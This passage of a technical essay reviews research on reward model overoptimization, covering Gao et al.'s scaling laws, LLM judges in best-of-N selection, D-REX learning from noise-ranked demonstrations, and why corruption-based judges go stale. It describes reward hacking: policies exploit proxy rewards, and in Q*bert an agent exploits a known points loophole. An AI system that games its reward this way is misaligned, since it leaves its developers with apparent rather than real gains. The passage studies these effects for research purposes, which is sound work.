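In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same problem in language models. They needed a true score for every output, so they replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against these proxies, and tracked the gold score.

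They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is 0 when the new model's outputs have the same probabilities as the original's and grows as they move apart. For best-of-n, the usual formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

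where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, for example, the peak is at a KL of 7.4, and by a KL of 55 the model is no better than when it started.

Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the curve could be predicted for other sizes. Reinforcement learning took more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Adding a KL penalty to training didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL.

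The problem also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality.

More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the best achievable gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$:

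$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The comparisons contain limited information about which answers are best, and once optimisation has used that information, it can't find better ones. Taken literally, the rule means that increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Both fit far better than growth in proportion to $M$, which explained 57.1%.

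These proxies were trained on comparisons of a model's ordinary answers, labelled by the same gold model that later scored the proxies, so synthetic corruptions did not cause their limits. A judge trained on corruptions faces the same limits, plus any loss in transfer from corruptions to real failures.

### Choosing among four answers

A judge can choose badly even with few candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. Landesberg then measured how much of the possible improvement the judge delivered:

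$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best answer} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. Tracking this difference raises a judge's overall correlation with the reference, but doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27.

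Ties made it harder to choose the best answer. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all get the same score, picking one at random gives 0.74 on average.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and the improvement was less consistent in stricter tests with four. In 500 of the pairs, one answer came from a model set up to be unhelpful. The judge was nearly perfect on these staged failures, which raised the overall figure.

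Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset without checking them, and errors in those scores would make the judge look worse. Even if the exact figures are off, a judge meant for choosing among answers to one prompt should be tested on that task, as RewardBench 2 does with its sets of four answers.

### When optimisation against corruptions worked

In robotics and games, optimising against a judge trained on corruptions has produced real improvement. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, started with a few mediocre demonstrations of a task, with no scores attached. Their method, D-REX, works in four steps:

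1. Train an agent to copy the demonstrations.
2. Make it take random actions some of the time. For Atari games, they used five noise levels from 2% to 100%, with 20 runs at each.
3. Train a reward model to give higher totals to runs with less noise.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward.

The new agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 59 and the new agent averaged 95. In the driving game Enduro, the best demonstration scored 134 and the new agent averaged 248. The agents' averages come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the method usually performs. The exception was Pong, where the agent scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q\*bert, the agent scored 22,544 against the best demonstration's 850, but it did so by exploiting a known loophole that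 gives almost unlimited points.

The method relies on more noise making behaviour worse. Brown and colleagues checked this in all nine tasks and found that performance fell almost steadily to the level of random play. Noise strength was therefore a reliable label, as it is for most distortions in KADID-10k. Noisy agents may also lose sooner, so the reward model could have learned merely to favour long games. To test this, they trained an agent rewarded only for staying alive, and it did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong.

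A correct ranking of the training runs doesn't guarantee success, because the new agent may reach situations that none of those runs contained. Brown and colleagues prove that the new agent will beat the demonstrator if

$$J^* - J_D \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\max_s|\epsilon(s)|}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible performance and the demonstrator's. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the new agent's behaviour is from the best possible, $\epsilon(s)$ is the reward model's error in situation $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. The condition uses the largest error in any situation, not the average, because optimisation may lead the agent to the situation where the error is largest. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a largest error of 0.01 adds 2 to the right side. A weak demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet, since it leaves more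 room for improvement.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks. Text generation is probably one such task. Random word choices turn an answer into nonsense, so a reward model trained on such examples might learn to prefer fluent answers but not true ones.

### Why a corruption set ages

Natural failures change as generators improve, partly because developers use judges to improve the generators. Suppose a model produces 100 faulty answers, 80 of type A and 20 of type B. A judge catches 90% of type A and 40% of type B, so its overall recall is 0.80. The developer then trains the model until it no longer makes the errors the judge catches. That leaves 8 faulty answers of type A and 12 of type B, and the judge misses all of them. The judge would still have a recall of 0.80 on a corruption set that imitates the original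 errors.

New methods also produce new kinds of failure, such as the invented textures in PIPAL. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) lists constantly changing distortions among the reasons nobody can fully verify an image judge.

An old corruption set can still be useful, depending on the model trained on it. Wu and colleagues took judges trained on KADID-10k, a corruption set from 2019, and tested them on AI-generated pictures. Two older networks, MUSIQ and MANIQA, scored 0.494 and 0.422, below NIQE's 0.533. But training on the same corruptions improved the vision-language model behind VisualQuality-R1.

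The obvious remedy is to keep collecting new failures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried two rounds of this with photographs in *Troubleshooting Blind Image Quality Models in the Wild*. They couldn't compare the judge, UNIQUE, with full-reference measures here, so they compared it with pruned copies of itself, which had some connections removed. Pruning tends to change a network's answers most on examples it has learned poorly, so disagreements between the copies and the original point to likely errors.

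UNIQUE had an SRCC of 0.729 on 200 random photographs from SPAQ, but only 0.137 on 200 that the gMAD search selected from the same collection.

For the main experiment, they searched 100,000 unrated photographs, had 20 people rate the selected pairs, and fine-tuned both the judge and its pruned copies.

| Judge | KonIQ-10k | First set of failures | Second set of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIQUE | 0.862 | 0.570 | 0.553 (after training on the first set) |
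| HyperIQA | 0.902 | 0.802 | 0.765 |

HyperIQA lost much less on the same photographs, which means many of the failures were specific to UNIQUE. Fine-tuning did improve UNIQUE, since each new version beat the last in gMAD competition. But the second search found failures at least as bad as those from the first, partly because the pruned copies had improved too. A model can therefore score low on newly found failures even though the previous round of training improved it.

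In these experiments, the judge's new training data came from a fixed pool of pictures, and no generator changed in response to the judge. Aouad and colleagues also leave for future work the case where developers collect new comparisons as they go. It is therefore still unknown how often a judge needs fresh examples from the current model.

Checking the selected outputs takes less work than renewing a whole training set. In the example at the start of this section, ten randomly chosen answers have only a 10% chance of including a flawed one. But 63% of the answers that win a best-of-100 selection are flawed, so a person who checks ten of those will almost certainly find the problem.
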